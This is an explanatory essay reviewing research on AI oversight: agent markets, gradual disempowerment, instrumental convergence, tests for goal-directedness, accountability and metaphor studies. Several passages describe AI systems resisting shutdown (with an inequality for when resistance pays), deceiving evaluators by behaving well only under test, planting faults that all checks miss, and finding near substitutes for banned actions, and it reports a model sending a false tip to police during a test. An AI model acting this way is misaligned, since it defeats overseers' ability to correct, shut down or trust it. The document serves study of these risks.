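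The financial report is an ordinary division of labour that anyone could predict from the list of agents. The danger comes from combinations that nobody has planned, so Tomašev and colleagues would monitor what groups of agents can do and look for clusters that are becoming unusually capable together.

They also want agents to trade in a controlled market with guarded connections to the internet, banks and infrastructure. Each agent would have an identity tied to its legal owner. Before a risky task, it would have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if it acted maliciously or negligently. An agent that tried to fill a shared database with 95% redundant text would pay a high fee. If transactions surged, automatic controls would slow particular agents first and, if necessary, stop all but essential activity. Safety standards for each agent, outside inspectors, liability law and insurance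 would add protection.

Tomašev and colleagues think such a network may be easier to govern than one powerful machine, because overseers can watch what passes between the agents even if they can't follow the reasoning inside them. This advantage applies only to agents in the market, and someone who runs an agent on a home computer has little reason to join. Safety checks also cost money, so careful agents may lose customers to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest safety certificates that customers would pay extra for. They also expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any known limit, so they would keep some limits secret. Many of these measures are still only proposals.

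### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, look at a similar mixture of people, institutions and AI systems, and fear that people will permanently lose influence over it. In the worst case, people could no longer afford food and land. This can happen without any machine seeking power, because employers, officials and customers only have to keep choosing whatever works better or costs less, and increasingly choose AI.

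The argument depends on why institutions serve people. One reason is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or boycotting. Another is that institutions need people. Pay for labour is about 60% of American economic output, and consumer spending, which comes largely from wages, is about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who may refuse an order. If AI does most of this work, institutions will have less reason to serve people.

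Kulveit and colleagues point to states that rely on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens, who tend to have less say in how they are governed. The comparison only partly supports the argument, because Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a healthy democracy. A government can therefore remain accountable after it stops depending on its citizens' taxes, at least if strong institutions already existed.

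If AI takes most jobs, the government could tax AI companies to pay everyone an income. This would solve the economic problem, since people could still buy what they need, but it would make a political problem more dangerous. People would depend on the government for money, while the government would no longer depend on them for taxes. The AI companies could also spend part of their profits on lobbying for lower payments.

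Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track AI's share of the economy and how many major company decisions AI makes. They also suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. In the longer term, they call for research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a civilisation of people and machines governed by human values. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a limit costs, the harder companies will try to evade it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

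*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. This objection weakens any forecast of when people will lose influence. It weakens the proposed mechanism less, because if AI still replaced most workers after a pause in progress, the pause would only have delayed the loss.

### Why one picture supports opposite forecasts

The hopeful and the alarmed authors agree that many AI systems will interact with people and institutions, but they disagree about what happens next because they add different assumptions. In the example of the labour department, Evans and colleagues assume that the AI auditor will be independent of the company and capable enough to catch it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies also influence governments. Tobacco companies used their wealth for decades to shape both policy and public attitudes,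 and an AI company could lobby to weaken the law that the auditor enforces. Both accounts describe the two institutions as parts of a connected system, but that description does not show which will prevail.

This view also assumes that people will keep a role. Evans and colleagues say that humans remain in the loop, but don't explain why a company would keep paying for them if AI worked better alone. Drexler argues that leaders can benefit from AI without giving up the final choice, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Speed may force armies and traders to let AI control missile defences and individual trades, he says, but leaders have more time for strategy. Kulveit and colleagues expect the reverse, because companies that insist on close human oversight will lose to rivals that don't.

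Drexler's argument is convincing for a president or a chief executive, who will want to keep power and can usually wait an hour. It is much weaker for an accountant or a soldier, whose employer can replace them with AI without giving up any control. Kulveit's team also doubt that leaders who rely on AI for advice really make the decisions. A minister who picks one of three plans has little control if the same system wrote all three and the minister can't judge them. Drexler would have competing systems criticise the plans, which helps if the minister can tell which criticism is better.

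Some of these assumptions can be tested. If AI spreads through most occupations and labour still receives about 60% of output, the first step of the alarmed account is wrong. If labour's share collapses but citizens keep their rights and their influence over governments for decades, its explanation of why institutions serve people is wrong.

### Does a single powerful system still matter?

Evans and colleagues write that belief in a monolithic singularity leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist". The possibility that a technology will never exist is a poor reason to abandon a policy. A city may sensibly build a barrier against a flood that never comes, depending on how likely the flood is, how much damage it would do and what the barrier costs. Evans and colleagues don't estimate the equivalents for AI or name the policies they have in mind.

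Their closest allies give reasons to keep such policies. Drexler thinks somebody will probably build a self-improving general agent unless others prevent it, because many people want to and advanced AI services would make it easier. Tomašev and colleagues would admit an agent to their market only if its developers had aligned it and overseers could reliably shut it down. Both requirements apply to individual systems and are worth having whether power ends up in one system or in thousands. Anthropic had reason to change the training of the model that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, even though that model was far from a singularity.

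The criticism does hold for a rule that covers only models above a certain level of ability, because a company could avoid the rule by connecting many weaker models. Regulators would have to test the combined system too.

A society of AI agents may not exist yet either. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that a society needs a large population of autonomous agents that interact over time under shared rules, each with objectives it can pursue even against the others. They conclude that no existing system qualifies. A team in which one agent plans a program, another writes it and a third reviews it doesn't qualify, because all three serve the same task. The "voices" in a reasoning model's working and the agents that prepare the financial report don't qualify either.

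This is only a definition, and a team that doesn't meet it can still do harm. But it suggests that a closely coordinated team is more like one powerful system than a society, however many models it contains. A regulator could then hold one owner responsible and test the whole team on the tasks it performs together. Shutting the team down would mean tracing and stopping every task it had passed to other agents.

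## The view that the framing hides machines that pursue goals

Shutting down a team of AI agents is harder still if the agents act to keep the team running. Some philosophers and AI researchers think any discussion of oversight should begin with this possibility. They distrust descriptions that leave out what an AI system is trying to achieve. Forests and road networks can frustrate the people who manage them, but they don't plan to. If an AI system does, a regulator who thinks of it as a forest may choose the wrong remedies.

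This view requires a definition of "trying" that applies to machines. The usual one is goal-directedness, the degree to which we can best predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it chooses actions for their effect on some outcome.

### Predicting behaviour from goals

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the laws of nature, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The design stance assumes that a thing will do what its designers built it to do. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or silicon chips.

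An observer who takes the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. Someone playing against a chess program, for example, can assume that it knows the position and wants to win. There may be dozens of legal moves, but only about half a dozen are any good, so the player can ignore the rest without knowing how the program works.

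People can take the intentional stance towards anything, but whether it helps them predict is a matter of fact. For example, someone could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, and correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett rejects this use of the stance because everybody already knew the lectern would stay put, so talk of wants adds no predictive power.

Even so, the intentional stance sometimes helps with things that few people would call agents. An electrician explained to Dennett how to protect a water pump from lightning by saying that lightning wants the best way to the ground and sometimes gets tricked into a worse one. An overseer deciding which AI systems pursue goals therefore needs a stricter test.

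### A test for agents

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water very well, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle square of three. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

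$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose that an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four. The two chances swap, though the cheese is as likely as before to be on the right. If the mouse has time to learn this and starts choosing left, it was choosing for the sake of the cheese. If it still chooses right, it may just have a habit of turning right.

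A river follows the slope at each point, wherever the slope leads. It can look like an agent because, when a landslide blocks it, the water rises and takes another route down, as if it were trying to reach the sea. But if an engineer digs a channel that slopes into a desert basin, the river will flow into the basin and evaporate there.

A thermostat is closer to the border between agents and non-agents. Dennett grants it a few crude beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. But if somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on as the room gets colder, so the thermostat by itself fails the test. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

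MacDermott, Fox and colleagues say in *Agency from a causal perspective* that most systems that learn by trial and error have a fixed policy after training. That policy won't adapt to a changed world, but the training process would have produced a different policy there. Overseers therefore need to examine what developers reward as well as the finished system. Language models blur the distinction between the training process and the finished system because, as the paper points out, people can teach them things in the prompt. A model that reads that one of its tools has stopped working can change its plan without further training.

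The test could help explain the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police. Researchers could tell the model that submitting a form no longer counts towards completing its task, then give it similar pages. If it stopped submitting forms, it had probably been submitting them to complete the task. If it continued, habit would be a better explanation. The instruction would need careful wording, since the model might take it as a hint not to submit forms.

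Kenton and colleagues also use their method to find a possible mistake in an earlier safety analysis. Systems that recommend online content may push people towards extreme views, because extreme views make clicks easier to predict. Other researchers had proposed rewarding such a system for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing anyone's opinions. But developers usually build the user model from records of past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the records and predictions would change, and training would produce a different recommender. The system may therefore still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. A diagram of who is connected to whom would have looked the same whether or not it was.

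### Why different goals lead to the same subgoals

An overseer may know that an AI system has goals without knowing what they are. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that some of the system's behaviour is still predictable. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) uses "drives" for tendencies that advanced AI systems will have unless their designers explicitly counteract them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009) gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. The robot has a reason to stop anyone from turning it off, because it would then play no more chess. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, which would improve its game, and to stop anyone from giving it a different goal, because it would then play less chess.

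An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues as a means to something else, as most people pursue money. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) thinks that agents with very different final goals will often share the instrumental goals of surviving, keeping their final goals unchanged, reasoning better, improving their technology and acquiring resources. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. It may apply even to an agent with a modest final goal. For example, an agent that has made the 32 paperclips it wanted could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, if checking had no downside for it.

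Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* objects that such arguments need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. It isn't enough that an action makes success slightly more likely, because the action may cost more than it gains. Let $V_{\text{on}}$ be the chance that an agent's goal comes about if the agent keeps running, and $V_{\text{off}}$ the chance if someone shuts it down. Let $s$ be the chance that an attempt to resist works, and $c$ the harm that the attempt does to the goal, for example by provoking its owners to delete its work. An agent that cares only about the goal will resist if

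$$s\,(V_{\text{on}} - V_{\text{off}}) > c$$

Suppose an agent writing a report has a 90% chance of finishing it if left running. If someone shuts the agent down, a colleague who has a 20% chance of finishing will take over. If resistance works half the time, it raises the chance that the report gets finished by $0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$, so the agent will resist unless the attempt itself lowers that chance by at least 35 percentage points. If the colleague is just as likely to finish, the agent has no reason to resist.

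The inequality shows when the argument applies. It may not apply to a system whose goal ends with today's task, or to one that can't do anything about a shutdown or never considers one. This could be why, as MacDermott and colleagues observe, navigation systems and content recommenders show no drive to preserve themselves although they are somewhat goal-directed. A navigation system, for example, compares roads and doesn't consider whether it will be switched off.

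Bostrom also notes that software can copy itself, so an agent may care little about any particular copy as long as its goal survives. If one copy doesn't resist being switched off, an overseer may therefore learn little about how the agent would react to retraining. Convergence is a good reason to check for these subgoals in capable systems that work on long tasks, though not to assume that every chatbot has them.

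### Why the remedies differ

Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments support the objection that the ecosystem framing hides machines that pursue goals, though neither was writing about complexity science. A farmer who sprays a field to kill aphids may also kill the ladybirds that eat them, and the aphids return in greater numbers. This resistance has no goal behind it, so if the farmer switches to a spray that spares ladybirds, nothing in the field will look for another way to bring the aphids back.

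An agent that selects actions for their effects does look for another way when one is blocked. *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a hypothetical AI system whose designers told it to make people happy. When they forbid it to give people heroin, it finds another drug with much the same effect, and when they forbid that too, it finds a third. Forbidding an action doesn't change how the system ranks the others, so the next best one is often very similar. Omohundro likewise expects a capable system to treat barriers "as problems to solve".

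If this is right, the remedies should differ. The farmer needs to find the interaction that caused the trouble and change it. The designers need to change what the system pursues or restrict it to an approved list of actions. They also have to assume that the system may work against the remedy, a possibility the farmer can safely ignore.

*Nearest unblocked strategy* sets out three conditions for the argument. The system must be searching for ways to satisfy some criterion, the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they value, and there must be more options than they can list. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works because no other square is a close substitute for it. A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a real case in which the argument applies. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko devised strategies for a naval wargame, and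 several times when a rule change ruled one out, it found another close by. Searching for winning fleets was enough to produce this behaviour, without any wish to survive or gain power.

### When checks fail together

Goals also affect how much safety a company gets from adding more checks. Suppose that a company checks AI-written code with an automatic test, a second AI model and a human reviewer, and that each misses 10% of serious faults. If the misses are independent, all three miss a fault with probability

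$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or 1 time in 1,000. But perhaps all three rely on the same incomplete description of what the code should do. If this one cause is behind every miss, the checks miss the same faults, and 1 in 10 gets through. Even a small overlap matters. If a shared cause defeats all three checks for 1% of faults, and their other misses are independent, about 1.1% of faults get through, more than ten times as many as the first calculation suggested.

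Engineers can discover shared causes without thinking about goals, and people who see AI as a complex system already warn that companies rely on the same few models. A goal-directed system adds a difficulty, because the 10% figure comes from faults that occur without regard to the checks. If a model plants a fault to achieve a goal, and has information about what the checks examine, it can choose a fault that all three will miss. Nearly every such fault might get through, however well the checks catch accidental faults. The company could test this by asking programmers to hide faults on purpose and counting how many the checks catch. Adding a fourth check and multiplying by 0.1 again would tell it little.

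### Behaving well and appearing to behave well

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky contrasts AI with cars. A company that crashes test cars gets a good idea of what will happen in real crashes, and if it misses a problem, it can usually recall the cars after a few accidents. The car behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

Karnofsky imagines developers who catch their AI systems deceiving people, change the training and then catch fewer deceptions. The systems may have become more honest, or they may have become better at deceiving, or better at judging when they would get caught, so that they deceive only when it is safe. Karnofsky compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean while rivals failed drug tests. Investigators later concluded that Armstrong had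 taken part in a very sophisticated doping programme.

Suppose one model in ten hides bad behaviour, and honest models always pass a certain test. If half of the hiding models fail, then hiding models make up about 5% of those that pass, down from 10% before the test. If the hiding models recognise the test and all pass, the share stays at 10%, so the developers learn nothing from a perfect result.

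Frequent surprise audits would help with a model that deceives only when it expects not to get caught, because the model would have to behave well most of the time. But Karnofsky thinks they would leave another problem, which he names after King Lear. Lear's daughters flattered him while he was deciding who would inherit his kingdom, and showed their contempt once they had it. An AI system might likewise behave well only until it can take power from people, and developers can't safely give it a real chance to do so as a test. Karnofsky therefore hopes that researchers will learn to detect deception by examining the inside of a model, and that supervisors with more computing power than the model will catch what ordinary tests miss.

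The argument is convincing that a model could pass a test while hiding something, but it doesn't show that any particular model is doing so. An overseer who treated every good result as a sign of deception could never learn from tests. The sensible response is to prefer tests that a deceptive model would find hard to recognise as tests.

### Do complexity authors leave out goals?

The complexity-science framing doesn't always hide machines that pursue goals, as Steinhardt's forecast of emergent goals shows. But a regulator could follow much of its other advice, such as building firebreaks between AI systems, without ever asking whether a system will look for a way across. Saying that goals "emerge" doesn't help the regulator find them either, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained that the word is often used in place of an explanation.

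Another reply is that pathogens and markets also evade control. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and traders move their business to wherever a new tax doesn't apply. These examples refute the claim that only a planning agent finds another route, and a regulator who had hospitals in mind would already expect AI systems to get around a ban. The comparison also covers part of Karnofsky's problem because, on Steinhardt's analogy with antibiotics, weak oversight can breed better deception without any planning by the model.

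Omohundro points out that evolution and economic competition act only on weaknesses that rivals are currently exploiting, whereas an AI system that plans can consider weaknesses no one has exploited yet. Evolution can also be slower. MacDermott and colleagues note that a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur. Bacteria also can't pretend to be weak while they are in a laboratory dish, so a doctor can trust the laboratory's result more than an overseer can trust a test that a model may recognise.

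Markets are a weaker example for this reply because traders have goals of their own. Volkswagen programmed its engines to control emissions properly only during laboratory tests, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxides. The programmers planned this, not the engines. Investigators who thought of the cars and tests only as parts of a network would have had less reason to measure emissions again on the road.

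### How many agents does a machine contain?

The strongest reply is that talk of agents can ascribe more unity to a model than it has. *Discovering Agents* itself gives the example of learning systems with two parts, an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts how much reward each action will bring. When Kenton and colleagues model the parts separately, they find two agents, one that follows the critic's advice and another that tries to predict rewards accurately. When they leave out that detail, they find one agent that tries to get reward. Both descriptions are correct. A third, which treats only the critic as an agent, wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the world.

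The number of agents therefore depends partly on which variables the researcher includes. The method can also undercount agents. When a person and a robot share a goal, it classes them as a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues accept is an error.

Greater intelligence may not solve this problem. MacDermott and colleagues say that it doesn't necessarily make a system pursue its goals more coherently. Bostrom suggests that advanced software agents might swap memories and skills so freely that they form a "functional soup" instead of a society of separate individuals. The goals of such a soup might differ from task to task. Experiments can measure how consistent the goals of real models are, but we can't infer this from the word "agent".

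This reply succeeds against anyone who assumes that each model has one fixed goal and will protect it no matter what. The convergence argument is weaker for a model whose aims change from task to task, because it has less reason to protect any of them for long. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* sensibly concludes from Dennett that we should ask how far it makes sense to treat a given AI system as an agent, instead of arguing about whether such systems "are" agents.

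The reply doesn't remove the need to look for goals, because a system can find ways round a rule during a single task. Suppose a shop stops its chatbot from giving refunds above £50, and the chatbot starts splitting large refunds into small ones. The shop bans this, and the chatbot sends out vouchers instead. The shop should find out what the chatbot's training rewards, perhaps customers' ratings, and change that before writing a third rule. It can do so without deciding whether the chatbot contains one agent, several or none.

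## The view that the framing hides responsible people and companies

Some critics worry that talk of ecosystems, networks and emergence hides the people responsible for what an AI system does. If the shop's chatbot learned from customers' ratings to hand out vouchers, somebody chose to train it on those ratings. Somebody at the shop let it issue vouchers without a clerk's approval, and lawmakers allowed shops to use such chatbots without a licence. The critics fear that letting a company say "the system did it" leaves nobody for customers to complain to or for courts to fine.

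The complexity literature gives critics of the framing some reason to worry. It claims that harm can arise without a defective part or a wrong decision. That may be true of a particular accident, but a company would want a judge to believe it about every accident.

### Accountability sinks

Dan Davies, an economist and former banking regulator, uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that produces decisions nobody takes responsibility for. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* illustrates the idea with a hotel company. An executive cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts, and later a guest arrives to find their room isn't ready. The executive never hears the complaint, because the guest can reach only the clerk, who did nothing to cause the delay and can offer a voucher but not a room.

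In Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), Davies recalls planning a book about how terrible such arrangements are. After about a year, Davies dropped the plan, having realised that no modern economy could run if individuals had to make every decision and answer for it personally. Sometimes we even want people to pass responsibility to a rule. A judge does this by following the law instead of a personal opinion, and an unpopular defendant benefits.

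Davies objects to broken feedback links, which leave the people affected by a decision unable to influence the system that made it. *The Unaccountability Machine, by Dan Davies* (2024), a review of his book, gives Toyota's stop cord as an example of a working link, because any worker who sees a problem can pull it to stop the assembly line. The shop can apply the same test to its chatbot. If the chatbot refuses a refund under a fixed policy, the arrangement is probably harmless as long as the customer can reach someone with the power to change the policy. It is an accountability sink if complaints go to a second chatbot that can only repeat the policy.

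Davies also proposes that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. This rule rightly protects the hotel clerk. But an executive could exploit it by giving up the power to intervene, for example by signing a five-year contract for a chatbot that the shop can't adjust. The rule therefore has to cover the decision to sign the contract as well as the chatbot's later decisions.

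Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, writes that accountability requires somebody who can request information about an action, discuss it with whoever acted, and impose a sanction. A customer can ask a chatbot why it refused a refund, but fining the chatbot would achieve nothing. The shop can produce its records, defend its policy and pay a fine, so a court needs to know which shop used the chatbot.

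Davies calls the market "a fantastic accountability sink" because politicians can present their own choices as unavoidable effects of the market. Companies could use the word "ecosystem" in the same way. A developer that releases a model before finishing the safety tests might say that the competitive ecosystem left it no choice, even though someone at the company chose the release date, perhaps under real pressure.

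### Design decisions and behaviour that nobody chose

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argues that AI systems' behavior results primarily from design decisions. Even a chatbot's varying answers to the same question come from a random element that its developers built in. If a system doesn't serve its purpose, its makers and operators adjust it, as they would any other tool. Rehak concludes that describing AI systems as agents diverts attention from the companies and public authorities that build, buy and use them.

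This criticism applies to the agent framing at least as much as to the complexity framing. Saying "the model was persistent" can hide a developer's responsibility just as well as saying "the network failed".

Rehak goes too far in denying that AI systems have any internal representation of their situation. A model that can change its plan after reading that a tool is broken presumably has some such representation. But the conclusion about responsibility doesn't depend on this denial. A dog has intentions of its own, and in many countries its owner still has to pay if it bites someone.

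A more serious problem for Rehak's argument is that developers don't choose most of what a model learns. Nobody at Anthropic decided that Claude Haiku 4.5 should send the Philadelphia police a false tip, but people did decide to run the test on live websites, and they wrote a list of prohibitions that didn't mention forms. They could have made both decisions differently without foreseeing the tip.

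According to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), the operator of a simpler machine is usually responsible for what it does, and the manufacturer is sometimes responsible if the machine departs from its specification. This works well for a lawnmower, but no specification covers everything a language model might write or do. The paper also warns that if many AI agents interact, responsibility may become "so diffuse as to lose its bite". It treats this as a gap to close with new norms, not as a reason to excuse everyone.

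### How other industries have used complexity

Companies in other industries have used complexity to argue against regulation. In *Nothing Can Be Done Until Everything Is Done*, Petticrew and colleagues (2017) searched industry websites, the trade press and the reports of parliamentary health committees for passages in which representatives of the alcohol, food, sugary drinks and gambling industries mentioned complexity. They grouped the passages by theme, worked out what the representatives were arguing for in each one and looked for contradictions.

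One common argument was that a problem has too many causes to be blamed on a particular product. When two New York teenagers sued McDonald's over their obesity, the company successfully argued that obesity has many causes and that the teenagers had to rule out the others. A British bookmaker said that problem gambling "is about the person not the specific product".

The industries also argued that regulation was too simple for such complex problems. The British Soft Drinks Association, for example, made this argument against a tax on soft drinks. In 2009 the World Health Organization held a public hearing on its alcohol strategy and received 37 submissions from producers of spirits, wine and beer. Twenty mentioned the complexity of the problem, and 25 opposed "one-size-fits-all" solutions.

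But the remedies the industries preferred were no more complex than the ones they rejected. They mostly recommended information, education and personal responsibility. The Portman Group, which represents the British alcohol industry on social responsibility, dismissed health warning labels as ineffective, but in the same document stressed the importance of labels with simple messages such as "Please enjoy responsibly".

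Petticrew and colleagues define the "complexity fallacy" as the idea that only complex solutions can address complex problems. Lung cancer has many causes, but smoking is the most important, and a government can restrict tobacco marketing without dealing with all the others.

Even when a harm has many causes, a single cause can account for a large share of it. Suppose that a developer records 100 incidents in which its models did something unwanted on a website. All 100 required live internet access, 60 also required a gap in the instructions, and 50 required slow monitoring. The shares add up to 210% because many incidents needed several causes. Closing the gap in the instructions would have prevented 60 incidents, even though those incidents had other causes too.

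The researchers looked for passages that mentioned complexity, so apart from the count of submissions to the World Health Organization, their study gives little evidence of how often these industries used the argument. They accept that public health problems are complex, but they object that the industries used complexity to argue against intervening, whereas health researchers use it to work out where to intervene.

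There is no proof that AI companies do the same. To find out, researchers could collect the companies' submissions to lawmakers, count how many cite complexity as a reason to reject a rule, and check whether the companies' own proposals are any more complex. Academics who describe AI as a complex system, such as Kolt and LaForge, often want more regulation, but a lobbyist could borrow their description and leave out their recommendations.

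### Does the wording change what people decide?

The claim that complexity metaphors hide who is responsible also depends on wording affecting judgement. If jurors would reach the same verdict about "an AI ecosystem" as about "this company's product", the metaphor would hide very little from them.

The best-known evidence comes from experiments on metaphors for crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in the invented city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. Both groups saw the same statistics. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group favoured enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56% of the virus group. The rest favoured social reform. Only 3% of the students said the metaphor had influenced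 them.

In a second experiment, changing only one word produced a similar gap, 71% against 54%. In a third, people supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before they read a report without either word, and the gap disappeared. In another pair of experiments, people said which aspect of the problem they would investigate. The metaphor affected their choice if it came in the first sentence of the report but not in the last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret the information that follows it. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), they again found an effect when people chose from a list of possible measures.

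Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, repeated this later version with some additions. One group read a text that called crime a "problem" instead of using a metaphor. Some participants read texts without the original's other figurative phrases, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". In two of the four experiments, people also ranked the measures before reading, so the researchers could see whether their views changed. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, but whether the text called crime a beast, a virus or a problem made no difference in any of the four experiments.

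The last of these experiments had 1,026 participants, enough to have a good chance of detecting even a small effect. An enforcement measure was the first choice of 189 of the 358 people who read about a beast (53%) and 187 of the 339 who read about a virus (55%). The beast metaphor should have raised support for enforcement, but support was about two percentage points lower. A 95% confidence interval, which gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, is

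$$-0.024 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.528 \times 0.472}{358} + \frac{0.552 \times 0.448}{339}} \approx -0.024 \pm 0.074$$

This range runs from ten points against the predicted effect to five points in its favor. The 18-point effect from 2011 is therefore very unlikely in this version of the test, though an effect of a few points remains possible. The task may explain part of the discrepancy, because the students in 2011 wrote their own suggestions, while Steen's participants ranked five measures.

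Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, report that the metaphors still had an influence, although public opinion on crime had meanwhile shifted. The effect probably exists in some conditions, but it seems fragile and may be small. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, a system for classifying metaphors in debates about AI policy, describes strategically chosen metaphors as "highly persuasive", but the crime experiments don't support such a strong claim.

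Researchers have begun to run similar experiments on AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants gave their views before and after reading a briefing that described an AI system in either humanlike or plain language. This design can test whether humanlike wording matters, but not the effect of words like "ecosystem" or "network". To test those, an experimenter could give two groups accounts of the same AI accident that differ only in whether they call the AI "part of a complex ecosystem" or "a product" of a named company, then ask who should pay.

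Facts about who did what can strongly affect how people assign blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged scenarios involving a person and an AI system. When the AI had little agency, participants blamed the person more, whether the person gave the instructions or carried them out. When the AI had medium agency, swapping these roles lowered its average rating as a cause from about 80 to 27. A company that wants to avoid blame may therefore gain more by hiding who gave the instructions than by choosing a metaphor.

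### Why the label doesn't settle who is responsible

Two people can also use the same label for AI and disagree about who should answer for it. In *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, Poudyal (2026) analysed the titles and abstracts of 366 publications about generative AI in higher education. AI was mentioned 2,050 times, more often than students or teachers, but the companies that provide it were mentioned only 25 times. Of the 166 expressions of obligation Poudyal found, two placed a duty on the providers and 33 didn't specify who had to act.

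Authors who call AI a "tool" wrote about AI doing things most often, about 119 times per hundred publications, even though the label might suggest that people are the ones who act. The figure was 75 for authors who treated AI as infrastructure, the label closest to a systems view. But the infrastructure group also used abstract nouns such as "governance" and "accountability" most often, and these can leave out who governs and who is accountable. Poudyal concludes that responsibility "cannot be read off labels alone".

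The study covers a single field, and its rules for matching actors with verbs are approximate, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The conclusion is still a useful correction to both sides, because neither banning the word "ecosystem" nor calling AI a tool would make anyone responsible.

Poudyal recommends saying who must do what and by which standard, who can demand a justification, and what happens if the responsible person fails. "AI outputs should be verified" leaves out most of this. "Students must check every citation against the original before they submit an essay" is much better, though it still needs somebody to enforce it.

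### Inevitable accidents or failures of control?

Safety engineers can reply that a systems view doesn't have to hide anyone, because one of their methods produces duties of this kind. But researchers who study accidents in complex systems disagree about how much control is possible.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow discussed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, not whether it had closed. The operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water.

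Perrow thought such accidents were bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are tightly coupled, meaning there is so little slack between steps that trouble spreads before anyone understands it. He also warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding interactions.

A company could use the word "inevitable" as an excuse, but Perrow drew the opposite conclusion. He objected to blaming operators, thought that the people who choose to build dangerous systems impose the risk on everyone else, and wanted to abandon nuclear power. His theory therefore bears mainly on whether to run a system at all, and is less useful to someone who has to make an existing system safer.

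Leveson, an accident researcher, agrees that accidents can happen without a faulty part. But *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats safety as a problem of control. On this view, an accident happens because the people and machines meant to keep a system within safe limits didn't do so, and investigators can find out why.

Analysts who use Leveson's method first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a control structure, a diagram that runs from lawmakers and managers down to operators and software. It shows what each of them controls and what information comes back. For every control action, the analysts ask whether harm could follow if the controller

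- doesn't take the action
- takes it when it is unsafe
- takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stops it too soon or continues it for too long.

Finally, they ask what could lead a controller to make each mistake. Often the controller misunderstands the situation, as the operators at Three Mile Island did. The answers become requirements for particular controllers.

### Applying Leveson's method to the false tip

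Anthropic's test shows how this would work for AI. One loss to prevent is wasted police time, and the hazard is a model under test submitting information to a real organisation. An analyst might assign the following duties.

| Controller | Duty | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Submit nothing to outside organisations during a test | It submitted a false tip |
| The people who designed the test | State this limit and enforce it technically | They prohibited several other actions but not submitting forms |
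| The people who monitored the test | Detect a submission quickly and stop the test | The police heard of the July tip only in October |
| Anthropic's managers | Allow live internet access only with these safeguards | The company switched off live access for internal tests afterwards |
| The police | Screen tips before detectives act on them | The tip ended up under spam |
| The federal government | Require prompt disclosure and penalise companies that fail to disclose | The White House told companies to disclose such incidents, without a stated penalty |

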